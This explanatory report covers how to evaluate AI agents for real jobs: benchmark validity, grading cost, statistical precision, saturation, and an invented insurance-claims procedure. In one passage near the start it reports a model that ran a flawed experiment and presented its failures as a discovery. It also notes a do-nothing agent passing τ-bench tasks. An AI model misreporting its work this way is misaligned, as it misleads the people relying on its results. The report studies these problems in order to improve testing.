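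A grader can know exactly what a job requires and still give a score that misleads an employer. Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own regular tasks, such as designing charts and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Yet if an employee had submitted this work, Epoch would have rejected each piece or sent it back for changes.

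In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. A grader checking the work item by item could give it credit for running the experiment and writing up the results, but a researcher who trusted the main finding would be wrong.

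Hong and colleagues point out that meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier ones. The failure of every task is also less striking than it sounds, because the tasks that remained were ones that still needed a person. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

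### Comparing models and delegating work

The Remote Labor Index judge ranked systems mostly in the right order, so it would have been useful to someone choosing between an older system and a new one, but it would have misled someone deciding whether to hand over the work. Its 17.9% acceptance rate for GPT-5.5 comes to about 43 of the 240 projects, while people accepted 15. If a company had sent clients everything the judge approved, at least 28 of those 43 deliveries would have been below standard.

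However, a cheap grader does not always preserve the order of models. METR converted its results into time horizons, where a model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time.

| | Time horizon according to tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
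| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests and the maintainers both ranked Claude 4.5 Sonnet first, but GPT-5 came second in the tests and tied for last with the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, and differences of a few minutes may be due to chance. Still, GPT-5's drop fits the maintainers' complaints about its code quality. The tests ignore code quality, which gives the biggest advantage to the model with the worst code quality.

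An automatic grader is therefore safest for comparing models when the gaps are large and the models fail in similar ways. When models are close, a difference in something the grader overlooks can decide the order. The Remote Labor Index judge scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 less than one point apart, although people accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5.

The judge's figure was about right for the older systems but almost three times too high for GPT-5.5, so dividing it by the judge's usual overestimate for past models would not have given the right level for GPT-5.5. To find the level for a new model, people have to grade at least some of that model's own work.

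## What realism costs in money and precision

Realistic benchmarks are expensive because an agent may work for hours on a single project and people then have to grade the result. Their makers can therefore afford few tasks, and the fewer the tasks, the more a score depends on chance. As a result, a cheaper test with more tasks can predict success at work better than a realistic benchmark, even if the cheaper test measures something slightly different from the work itself.

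### The bill for testing one model

In its mid-2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety let agents spend up to $50 on each project. It allowed Fable 5 $150 because that model costs more to run. With 240 projects, a test could cost at most $12,000 for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 and $36,000 for Fable 5. Actual costs were probably lower, since the Center chose caps that most projects would not reach.

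Grading adds to that cost. Mazeika and colleagues report that when the benchmark came out, three evaluators judged each project, taking 11.4 minutes each on average. That is about 137 hours of work per model. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to disagree more as agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time, which would raise the cost further. GDPval takes even longer to grade. If three experts compare each of three attempts at the 220 public tasks, and each comparison takes an hour, grading one model takes about a year of full-time work.

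Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, says that manual grading makes it difficult to test new agents often. An AI judge would be cheaper, but when the Center tried one, it greatly overstated the newest models' scores.

Benchmarks that a program can grade cost much less. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. Ndzomga (*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, 2026) gives the median cost per agent for seven of these benchmarks. The medians add up to $790 for 982 tasks, four times as many as the Remote Labor Index has.

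On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

### What 240 projects can tell apart

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is:

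standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Fable 5's score of 15.8% on 240 projects has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from about 11% to 20%. To get the standard error of the difference between two models' scores, we square each model's standard error, add the squares and take the square root.

| Models compared | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
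|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 7.5 points | 3.0 points | 1.7 to 13.3 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 2.1 points | 2.4 points | −2.6 to 6.7 |

Fable 5 is very probably better than Opus 4.8 at projects like these, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, so a reader who sees 8.33 above 6.25 has no warning of this.

When two models have attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them task by task, which is more precise. That wouldn't settle the order here. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15. At best for Opus 4.8, it completed the same 15 as GPT-5.5 and five more. But if the models were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that one model completed all five of the projects on which they differed, which is more than the 1 in 20 that researchers usually accept.

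By Miller's sample-size formula, a benchmark would need about 2,400 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.1 points between two models tested separately. Testing each model could then cost up to $120,000 and require 1,400 hours of grading. If the models tended to succeed on the same projects, with a correlation of 0.5, comparing them project by project would require about half as many projects.

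Generating tasks automatically is a cheap way to get more of them, but it can make a score look more precise than it is. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a test of routine office tasks, such as finding figures in a database, made by Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI. A program fills 19 templates with random details to make 570 tasks, and most models attempt each task eight times, giving 4,560 results. If those results were independent, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 0.7 points. If a model always passed or always failed the tasks from a given template, the test would in effect have only 19 tasks, and the standard error would be 11.5 points. The true standard error for office tasks in general lies between the two. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions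 about each passage.

### When a cheaper test predicts better

Chance weakens the correlation between a test and anything it is supposed to predict. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation is the one we would see if luck played no part in the test scores, while reliability is the share of their variation that does not come from luck. If a test's makers multiply the number of tasks by *k*, its reliability changes from *r* to:

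new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose a realistic test has a true correlation of 0.90 with success at a job, but its reliability is only 0.50 because it has few tasks. Suppose also that a cheap index has a true correlation of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.95.

| Test | True correlation | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap index | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
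| Realistic test | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Realistic test, twice the tasks | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Realistic test, four times the tasks | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In this example, the index is the better guide until the realistic test has twice as many tasks. After that, the realistic test is better, because its correlation can approach 0.90 as it grows, while the index's can never exceed 0.75. A company with a small testing budget might therefore do better with the index, even though it measures something slightly different from what the company wants to measure.

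A test's reliability also depends on how much the models differ. We can estimate it for the Remote Labor Index by comparing the spread in the number of projects each system completed with the spread that luck alone would produce. For all 15 systems on the leaderboard, which completed between 2 and 38 projects, reliability is about 0.90. Without the three newest, the range shrinks to between 2 and 10 projects and reliability falls to about 0.07, so luck could explain almost all of the differences among the other 12. This estimate is probably too low, because it treats luck as separate for each system even though they all attempted the same projects. Still, the benchmark is much better at showing that Fable 5 was an advance than at ranking earlier systems.

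Graders can get more information from each project by comparing two agents' work directly, even when a client would reject both. Mazeika and colleagues did this to calculate Elo ratings, which showed progress that the automation rate was too coarse to detect. But these comparisons took longer, at 17.4 minutes each, and graders agreed on only 56.9% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

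### Running the same agent again

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. The attempts often diverged within the first few percent of the agent's text, and small early differences led to different strategies.

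*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain on this benchmark, and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. At Ndzomga's median price of $3.26 a task, one run of all 500 tasks costs about $1,600. Nine runs would cost about $15,000 and 36 runs about $59,000.

Repeated runs also can't remove the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. If the aim is to learn about similar work in general, new tasks are a better use of the money after a few repeats.

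An agent's average score can stay steady from run to run while its results on individual tasks vary widely. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet on 16 of the 32 cases it passed in some runs and failed in others. On an expense claim in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test that uses real business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A company that processes expense claims would care more about that drop than about an average over many kinds of task.

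### Websites and customers that change

When a task relies on live websites, it can become harder or easier as they change, so a later model's score is not strictly comparable with an earlier one's. *SaaS-Bench* resets its software to the same starting state before each run, which isn't possible with a live website. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, often on the web, and Brand and Burnham found two public tasks whose links no longer worked. About 5% of the tasks are set on a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is probably easier for a model that can look up what happened.

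Technical problems add to the noise. On three of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. Kapoor and colleagues don't show that the obstacle caused each failure, and coping with a broken website is part of many jobs. But if the obstacles differ from run to run, two equally good agents can get different scores. APEX-Agents avoids this problem by cutting off web access, so it doesn't test web use, which is an ordinary part of office work.

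Simulated customers also make scores less repeatable, because they may answer the same question differently each time. Success rates depend on which model plays the customer, as they did in the shopping experiment that Caban cites. To compare agents tested months apart, evaluators would have to keep the same simulated customer, but they may not be able to. Kapoor and colleagues found that some AI providers replace a model without changing its name or telling users.

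### Tools, time limits and budgets

An agent's score depends partly on the resources and tools its testers provide. The first tests on the Remote Labor Index had a budget of $30 a project and a total time limit of one hour, for work that took professionals 29 hours on average. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in one scaffold used a Linux desktop and could not run Photoshop, so they had to use GIMP, a less capable program. Agents in the other scaffold relied on a separate model, Veo 3, to make videos, so they were limited by its difficulty rendering text. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects in one scaffold and 0.8% in the other, a difference of only two projects.

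By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where useful, a powerful graphics processor. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and added a second agent to criticise the work. The rise in the top score from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better setups.

Some evidence suggests that the setup was not the main cause. Opus 4.5 was tested with earlier improvements, including more software and a much longer time limit, and still completed only 3.75% of projects. But it was tested before the critic and the other later changes were added. Running an older model in the new setup would show how much those later changes added, but it would cost up to $12,000 and require another 137 hours of grading.

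APEX-Agents may also have limited models' performance. Its original scaffold offered 79 tools, many of which only wrapped standard Python software that models can already use. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would have done better by writing the code directly.

Different setups can also produce very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares tables that AI companies published within a week of each other. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scored 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6% in Anthropic's table, but they scored 50.3% and 46.7% in Meta's. Both tables put Opus 5 first, so a buyer choosing between the two models would have reached the same decision from either, but could not have known whether Opus 5 could do a quarter of the tasks or half of them.

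The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct, so testing every model in the same scaffold would have favoured one company's models.

Kapoor and colleagues recorded each agent's cost and accuracy. Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 on Online Mind2Web, nine times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5, but their accuracy differed by only two points. With 300 tasks, a gap that small could be due to chance. Extra reasoning, which usually costs more, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Each comparison used single runs, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, but it does show that paying for more reasoning does not reliably improve it.

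Cost also changes how the Remote Labor Index results look. If every project had used its full budget, Fable 5 would have cost about $950 per accepted project and Opus 4.8 about $600, which is roughly what the freelancers' work cost on average. These figures are upper limits, but they leave out the time a client would spend finding the acceptable work. Fable 5's automation rate was almost twice that of Opus 4.8, but a buyer could not tell from the rate alone which model was better value.

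### Testing on fewer tasks

If evaluators only want to rank agents, they can skip the tasks that almost every agent passes or almost every agent fails, because those tasks do little to distinguish between agents. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the full benchmark's ranking. Even for agents in unfamiliar scaffolds, the best method ordered about 90% of pairs of agents the same way the full benchmark did.

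Predictions of the actual scores held up less well. The share of variation they explained fell from 90% to 65% when the agent used a scaffold that was not in the earlier data. The rankings also covered agents of widely different ability, so the pairs ranked in the wrong order may well be the closely matched ones that a buyer would most want to tell apart.

This shortcut would not work on the Remote Labor Index. A project would qualify only if at least 5 of the 15 systems on the leaderboard had completed it. The systems completed 139 projects in total, counting a project once for each system that completed it, so at most 27 of the 240 projects could qualify. Similarly, Ndzomga left SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, out of the main results because only four of its 65 tasks fell in the middle range. The most demanding realistic benchmarks are expensive to run and hard to shorten.

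### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark that costs a lot to build may be useful for only a short time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks to see how many could still separate the best models. For each one, they divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap, and converted the result, *R*, into an index:

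saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means that the gap between first and fifth is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Saturation was high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The increase with age was not statistically significant, but many benchmarks stopped separating the top models within two years.

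The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark with 400 questions counted as having 20. When they used the actual numbers instead, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little. The formula also helps explain their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. They found no sign that keeping questions private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

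Realistic benchmarks have not lasted much longer. Top scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and SWE-bench Pro all passed 80% within a year of release, although changes to the tests and copied answers explain some of the rise. Replacing such a benchmark means paying experts again. The 550 original work samples for the Remote Labor Index cost about $22,500, before any review or cleaning.

Saturation of a valid benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. A bank whose work closely resembled such a benchmark would learn that several models could probably do that work, and could then choose among them on price.

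## How to choose a proxy for a given job

Before relying on a benchmark's scores, the bank would have to find out how closely the tasks resemble its own work. Published guidance only partly helps with this. A document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI testing, doesn't cover how to build one's own evaluation or interpret results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, is closer to what a company needs because it gives a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more practical advice, mostly for people building a product on top of a model.

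This advice and the evidence on prediction, gaming, grading and cost suggest a procedure with eight steps.

| Step | Error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | Testing far more, or far less, than the decision needs | Some discussion |
| 2. Describe the work and its mix | Picking a model that is good at the wrong cases | Sorting past cases by type and estimating what errors cost |
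| 3. Define success as the recipient would | Counting work that someone has to redo | Experts' time |
| 4. Draw tasks from past cases | Testing on tidier work than the job supplies | Cleaning up old records |
| 5. Keep some cases unseen | Mistaking a well-tuned prompt for a capable agent | Fewer cases to learn from |
| 6. Check the grader against people | Approving work that only looks right | Grading a sample by hand for each new model |
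| 7. Run each case several times | Relying on a lucky attempt | Several times the running cost |
| 8. Compare scores with early results in use | Keeping a test that predicts nothing | A supervised trial |

### How much testing the decision needs

Under NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, evaluators should first write down what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether a benchmark measures that thing directly or is only a proxy for it (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which people can observe directly, from a construct such as reasoning, which they cannot. For example, an insurer should measure the share of claims a model settles correctly, which is a criterion, and does not need to know whether the model reasons well about insurance.

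A public ranking is enough to draw up a shortlist. The list only has to contain a good model, so it hardly matters if the ranking swaps first and fourth place. A ranking is also enough when mistakes do little harm and the choice is easy to reverse. If a company's staff will read every email a model drafts, and the company can switch models next month, a week of testing would probably cost more than it saved.

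Rankings are least useful for the final choice between leading models. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week in February 2026 with nearly identical benchmark scores. People could not tell from the scores which to use, and found the differences by working with both.

A company that needs a rough idea of how well AI can do a job can consult a realistic public benchmark whose tasks and standard of success are close to that job. If the best model fails most tasks that resemble the company's easier work, a trial is probably not worthwhile. The company should read some of the tasks and look for results in its own field, because the overall score reflects the benchmark's mix of work rather than the company's.

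A trial in real use is necessary when mistakes would be serious or hard to undo, or when the outcome depends on how people and the model work together, as it did in the Oxford medical study. The amount of supervision matters too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone who checks its work but not to work alone.

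### An invented example: insurance claims

Suppose an insurer wants a model to handle claims. The insurer sorts last year's claims into routine cases, cases the usual rules don't cover, and disputes. It then estimates what an error costs in each group and tests two models.

| | Share of claims | Cost of an error | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 70% | $5 | 90% | 97% |
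| Exceptions | 20% | $50 | 85% | 80% |
| Disputes | 10% | $500 | 80% | 66% |

The insurer can summarise these results in at least three ways. It can average the three success rates, weight them by each group's share of the work, or calculate the expected loss from errors:

expected loss per claim = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> × (1 − *s*<sub>k</sub>) × *c*<sub>k</sub>

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of claims in group *k*, *s*<sub>k</sub> is the model's success rate on them, and *c*<sub>k</sub> is the cost of an error. For 100 claims, model A's expected loss is $35 on routine cases, $150 on exceptions and $1,000 on disputes. For model B, the losses are $10.50, $200 and $1,700.

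| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85% | 81% | A |
| Average weighted by the mix of work | 88% | 90.5% | B |
| Expected loss per 100 claims | $1,185 | About $1,911 | A |

Even if every test case were a real claim from the insurer's own files, the choice of model would still depend on how the cases are weighted. Weighting by frequency alone makes the test more faithful to the work but favors the model that loses more money. The plain average favors the one that loses less, but only because treating disputes as a third of the work happens to make up for ignoring how much they cost.

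The insurer won't know the costs exactly, so it should check how far off its estimates would have to be to change the choice. Per 100 claims, B makes 4.9 fewer routine errors than A, but 1 more error on exceptions and 1.4 more on disputes. At the estimated costs, those extra errors come to $750 (1 × $50 + 1.4 × $500). B would therefore be cheaper only if a routine error cost more than about $153 (750 ÷ 4.9), about 30 times the estimate, so rough estimates are good enough here. If all errors cost the same, however, B would be the better choice because it makes fewer of them.

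The breakdown also shows where to keep people involved. Disputes account for 84% of A's expected loss, or $100 per dispute. If an experienced claims handler gets 95% of disputes right, the expected loss falls to $25 per dispute, so the insurer should give disputes to the handler as long as this adds less than $75 to the cost of handling each one. The insurer should also calculate its current staff's expected loss on all claims, since A could be better than B and still be worse than the current staff.

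OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* works through a similar calculation for an imaginary company that checks expense receipts. The system got merchants' names wrong 85% of the time, more often than anything else it extracted, but those mistakes had no apparent effect on the decision that mattered, whether to audit the receipt. An engineer looking only at error rates would have fixed them first. On 20 test receipts, the system missed one that needed an audit and flagged one that didn't, and OpenAI estimated that audit errors at these rates would add $63,000 a year to costs.

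That figure is far less certain than it looks, because only eight receipts needed an audit. The system missed one of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate from under 1% to just over 50%. The calculation is useful for deciding which errors to fix first, but not for setting a budget.

### What counts as success

The person who receives the work should decide what counts as success. For an insurance claim, success might mean the claimant gets the right amount with an explanation they can follow, and nobody at the insurer has to reopen the file. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends giving this job to a small team that includes engineers and experts in the work. The team writes down the system's purpose, describes success at each step, and collects dozens of example inputs with the results it wants.

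Anthropic suggests that a definition is clear enough if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether a result passes. If two claims handlers often disagree, the insurer has to settle its standard before it can use it to judge a model.

A careless definition of success can reward an agent for doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench's airline customer service tasks. Some customers request things the airline doesn't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts these tasks as successes if the booking stays the same. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Running a do-nothing agent through the test would reveal the problem at almost no cost.

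Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from problems like this. It covers whether passing a task requires the ability being tested, whether the grading detects real success, and whether the benchmark's developers report its limits. The team applied it to ten well-known benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven, and incomplete reporting in all ten.

Published advice differs on whether to give credit for completing part of a task. Anthropic recommends it, giving the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Such an agent is clearly better than one that fails immediately, and a developer would want the score to reflect that. But the customer still has no refund, so a company deciding whether to delegate this work to the agent should count the case as a failure and use partial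 credit only to see where the agent goes wrong.

Evaluators differ in a similar way over whether to check how an agent reaches its result. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced and not the path it took, because agents often find valid methods that the designers didn't expect. The Princeton researchers also checked the full record of each attempt for broken rules, such as a failure to verify a customer's identity. Both approaches make sense for insurance claims. The insurer shouldn't care in what order an agent opens the files, but it should care whether the agent checks who is making the claim, because an agent that skips this check pays the right amount only by luck.

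### Which cases to test

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. It argues that this is enough early on because each change to a new agent tends to have a large effect. But failures are not a fair sample of the work, so an insurer that tests only on cases that went wrong will learn what to fix but will probably underestimate the share of claims the agent can handle. To estimate that share, it needs a random sample of past cases from each group.

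The insurer should also test a higher proportion of expensive cases than its workload contains. OpenAI advises including rare cases that are costly to get wrong. If the insurer draws 100 claims in proportion to its workload, only 10 will be disputes, and the estimated difference in loss between A and B will have a standard error of about $990, more than the difference itself. With 20 routine cases, 30 exceptions and 50 disputes, the standard error falls to about $450. The insurer then weights each type of case by its true share of the workload when it calculates the loss. Even with this test, the insurer can't be sure that A is cheaper. It would need about 80 disputes for the difference to reach two standard errors.

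The sample should include cases that call for opposite responses. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it used some questions that needed a search and others that the model could answer without one. A test with only the first kind would have favoured a model that searched for everything. Similarly, an insurer's test needs both claims to pay and claims to refuse.

Evaluators disagree about how clearly a task should be worded. Anthropic wants everything the grader checks to be clear from the task description. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that the coding company Cursor deliberately keeps the descriptions in its test, CursorBench, short because developers' requests are often vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one of its tasks, which is just an error report followed by the word "fix".

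The two positions are compatible if the request is vague but the standard of success is clear. A claimant may write three confused sentences about a burst pipe, and two experienced handlers may still agree on what the insurer owes. If they can't agree, the right response may be to ask the claimant a question, and the test should give credit for that.

### Keeping the test honest

A team that adjusts its instructions until an agent passes every test case may have fitted the instructions to those cases. In OpenAI's receipt example, engineers rewrote the prompt to fix two wrong audit decisions and ran the same 20 receipts again. The old errors disappeared, but two new ones appeared. Even 20 correct decisions would have been weak evidence about the next receipt, because the engineers had used those 20 receipts to write the prompt. The insurer should set some cases aside at the start and use them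 only for the final comparison.

Filling templates with random details, as Roig does, stops an agent from relying on memory to pass, but it doesn't add new kinds of case. For example, an insurer that changed the names, dates and amounts in an old dispute would still be testing the agent on the same kind of dispute.

Zhu and colleagues encourage benchmark makers to publish their tasks and grading software and to take measures against contamination. A company testing for its own use doesn't need to convince outsiders, so it should keep its test cases private, which its customers' privacy may require anyway.

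The checklist also calls for a test environment that stays frozen after release. In OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, for example, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks, and one agent's score on that section came out 28 points too low. Anthropic, by contrast, considers a test a "living artifact" that needs constant upkeep, and Cursor replaces tasks every few months as developers' habits change.

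A company can get both benefits by freezing each version and releasing a new one when the work changes. It should then run at least one model on both versions. Otherwise it can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier set of claims.

### Checking the grader and repeating the test

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend checking AI graders against experts. Anthropic also suggests grading each part of a task with a separate model and letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Anthropic considers occasional human review enough once the grader is reliable, while OpenAI wants experts to keep auditing it regularly. OpenAI's advice seems safer when a company changes models, since the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index scored older systems about right but newer ones much too high. If a claims handler needs ten minutes to judge a claim, checking 50 results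 takes about eight hours for each new model.

People should also read a model's failed attempts, because the test may be at fault. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the answer key said "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. When a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic thinks the most likely explanation is a broken task. Test makers can guard against broken tasks by writing a solution for each task and confirming that it passes.

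The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. Repetition shows whether an agent fails the same cases every time or different cases on different runs, which affects how a company can use it. Suppose model A scores 80% on disputes because it always fails when a claim involves two insurers and succeeds otherwise. The insurer can send those claims to a person. If A instead has a 20% chance of failing any dispute, the insurer can't predict which ones it will fail, so a person has to check them all.

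Repeating the same wording isn't enough, however. Agents in the study often coped well with technical faults but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently. Two or three rewordings of each claim would test for this, though each one adds to the cost.

### Comparing the scores with results in use

Many companies that already use agents skip most of these steps. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or in pilot projects. They found that 74% of these agents depended mainly on human evaluation, and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. Those teams relied on expert feedback or A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions of a system and compare the results. Suitable benchmarks were scarce, and the teams found it hard to build their own.

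The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional contacts, and it cannot show whether these teams would have done better with a test. One reason to think they would have is that, according to Anthropic, a team without a test can spend weeks trying out a new model, while a team with one can often upgrade in days. For products for outside customers, OpenAI recommends using such tests alongside A/B tests, not in place of them.

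The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed often released an agent to their own staff first, where errors did less harm and more people could watch for them. The insurer could be even more cautious by having model A prepare decisions on 300 new claims while handlers decide the same claims as usual, so that no customer is affected. The handlers should decide before seeing A's answers, so that they aren't influenced by them.

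The insurer can then compare A's errors with the test's predictions for each type of claim. A sample of 300 should include about 30 disputes, and the test predicts that A will get about six wrong. If A gets 12 wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a true error rate of 20% would produce a result that bad in only about one in 100 samples. The disputes in the test were probably too easy, or this year's are different. Comparing ranks would tell the insurer much less, because with only two models, a worthless test would put them in the right order half the time.

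Cursor continually compares models' scores on CursorBench with measures from live use. It takes the benchmark's tasks from its engineers' past sessions, pairing each request with the code they finally accepted into the project. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. This is good support for testing on one's own past work, but it is a company's account of its own test, and the live measures are proxies too. Cursor also offers its own models, which gives it a reason to prefer a test on which they do well, although Anthropic calls Cursor an unusually neutral judge because it offers every major model.

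A trial like the insurer's doesn't show how handlers will behave once they rely on the model, and some errors will appear only when a claimant appeals months later. The insurer could next let A settle routine claims, where an error costs $5, and have a handler approve everything else.

The insurer should repeat the test whenever it changes models, even if the new one ranks higher on every leaderboard. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break a system whose prompts and tools were built around the old one, and that some teams therefore keep older models running alongside newer ones.
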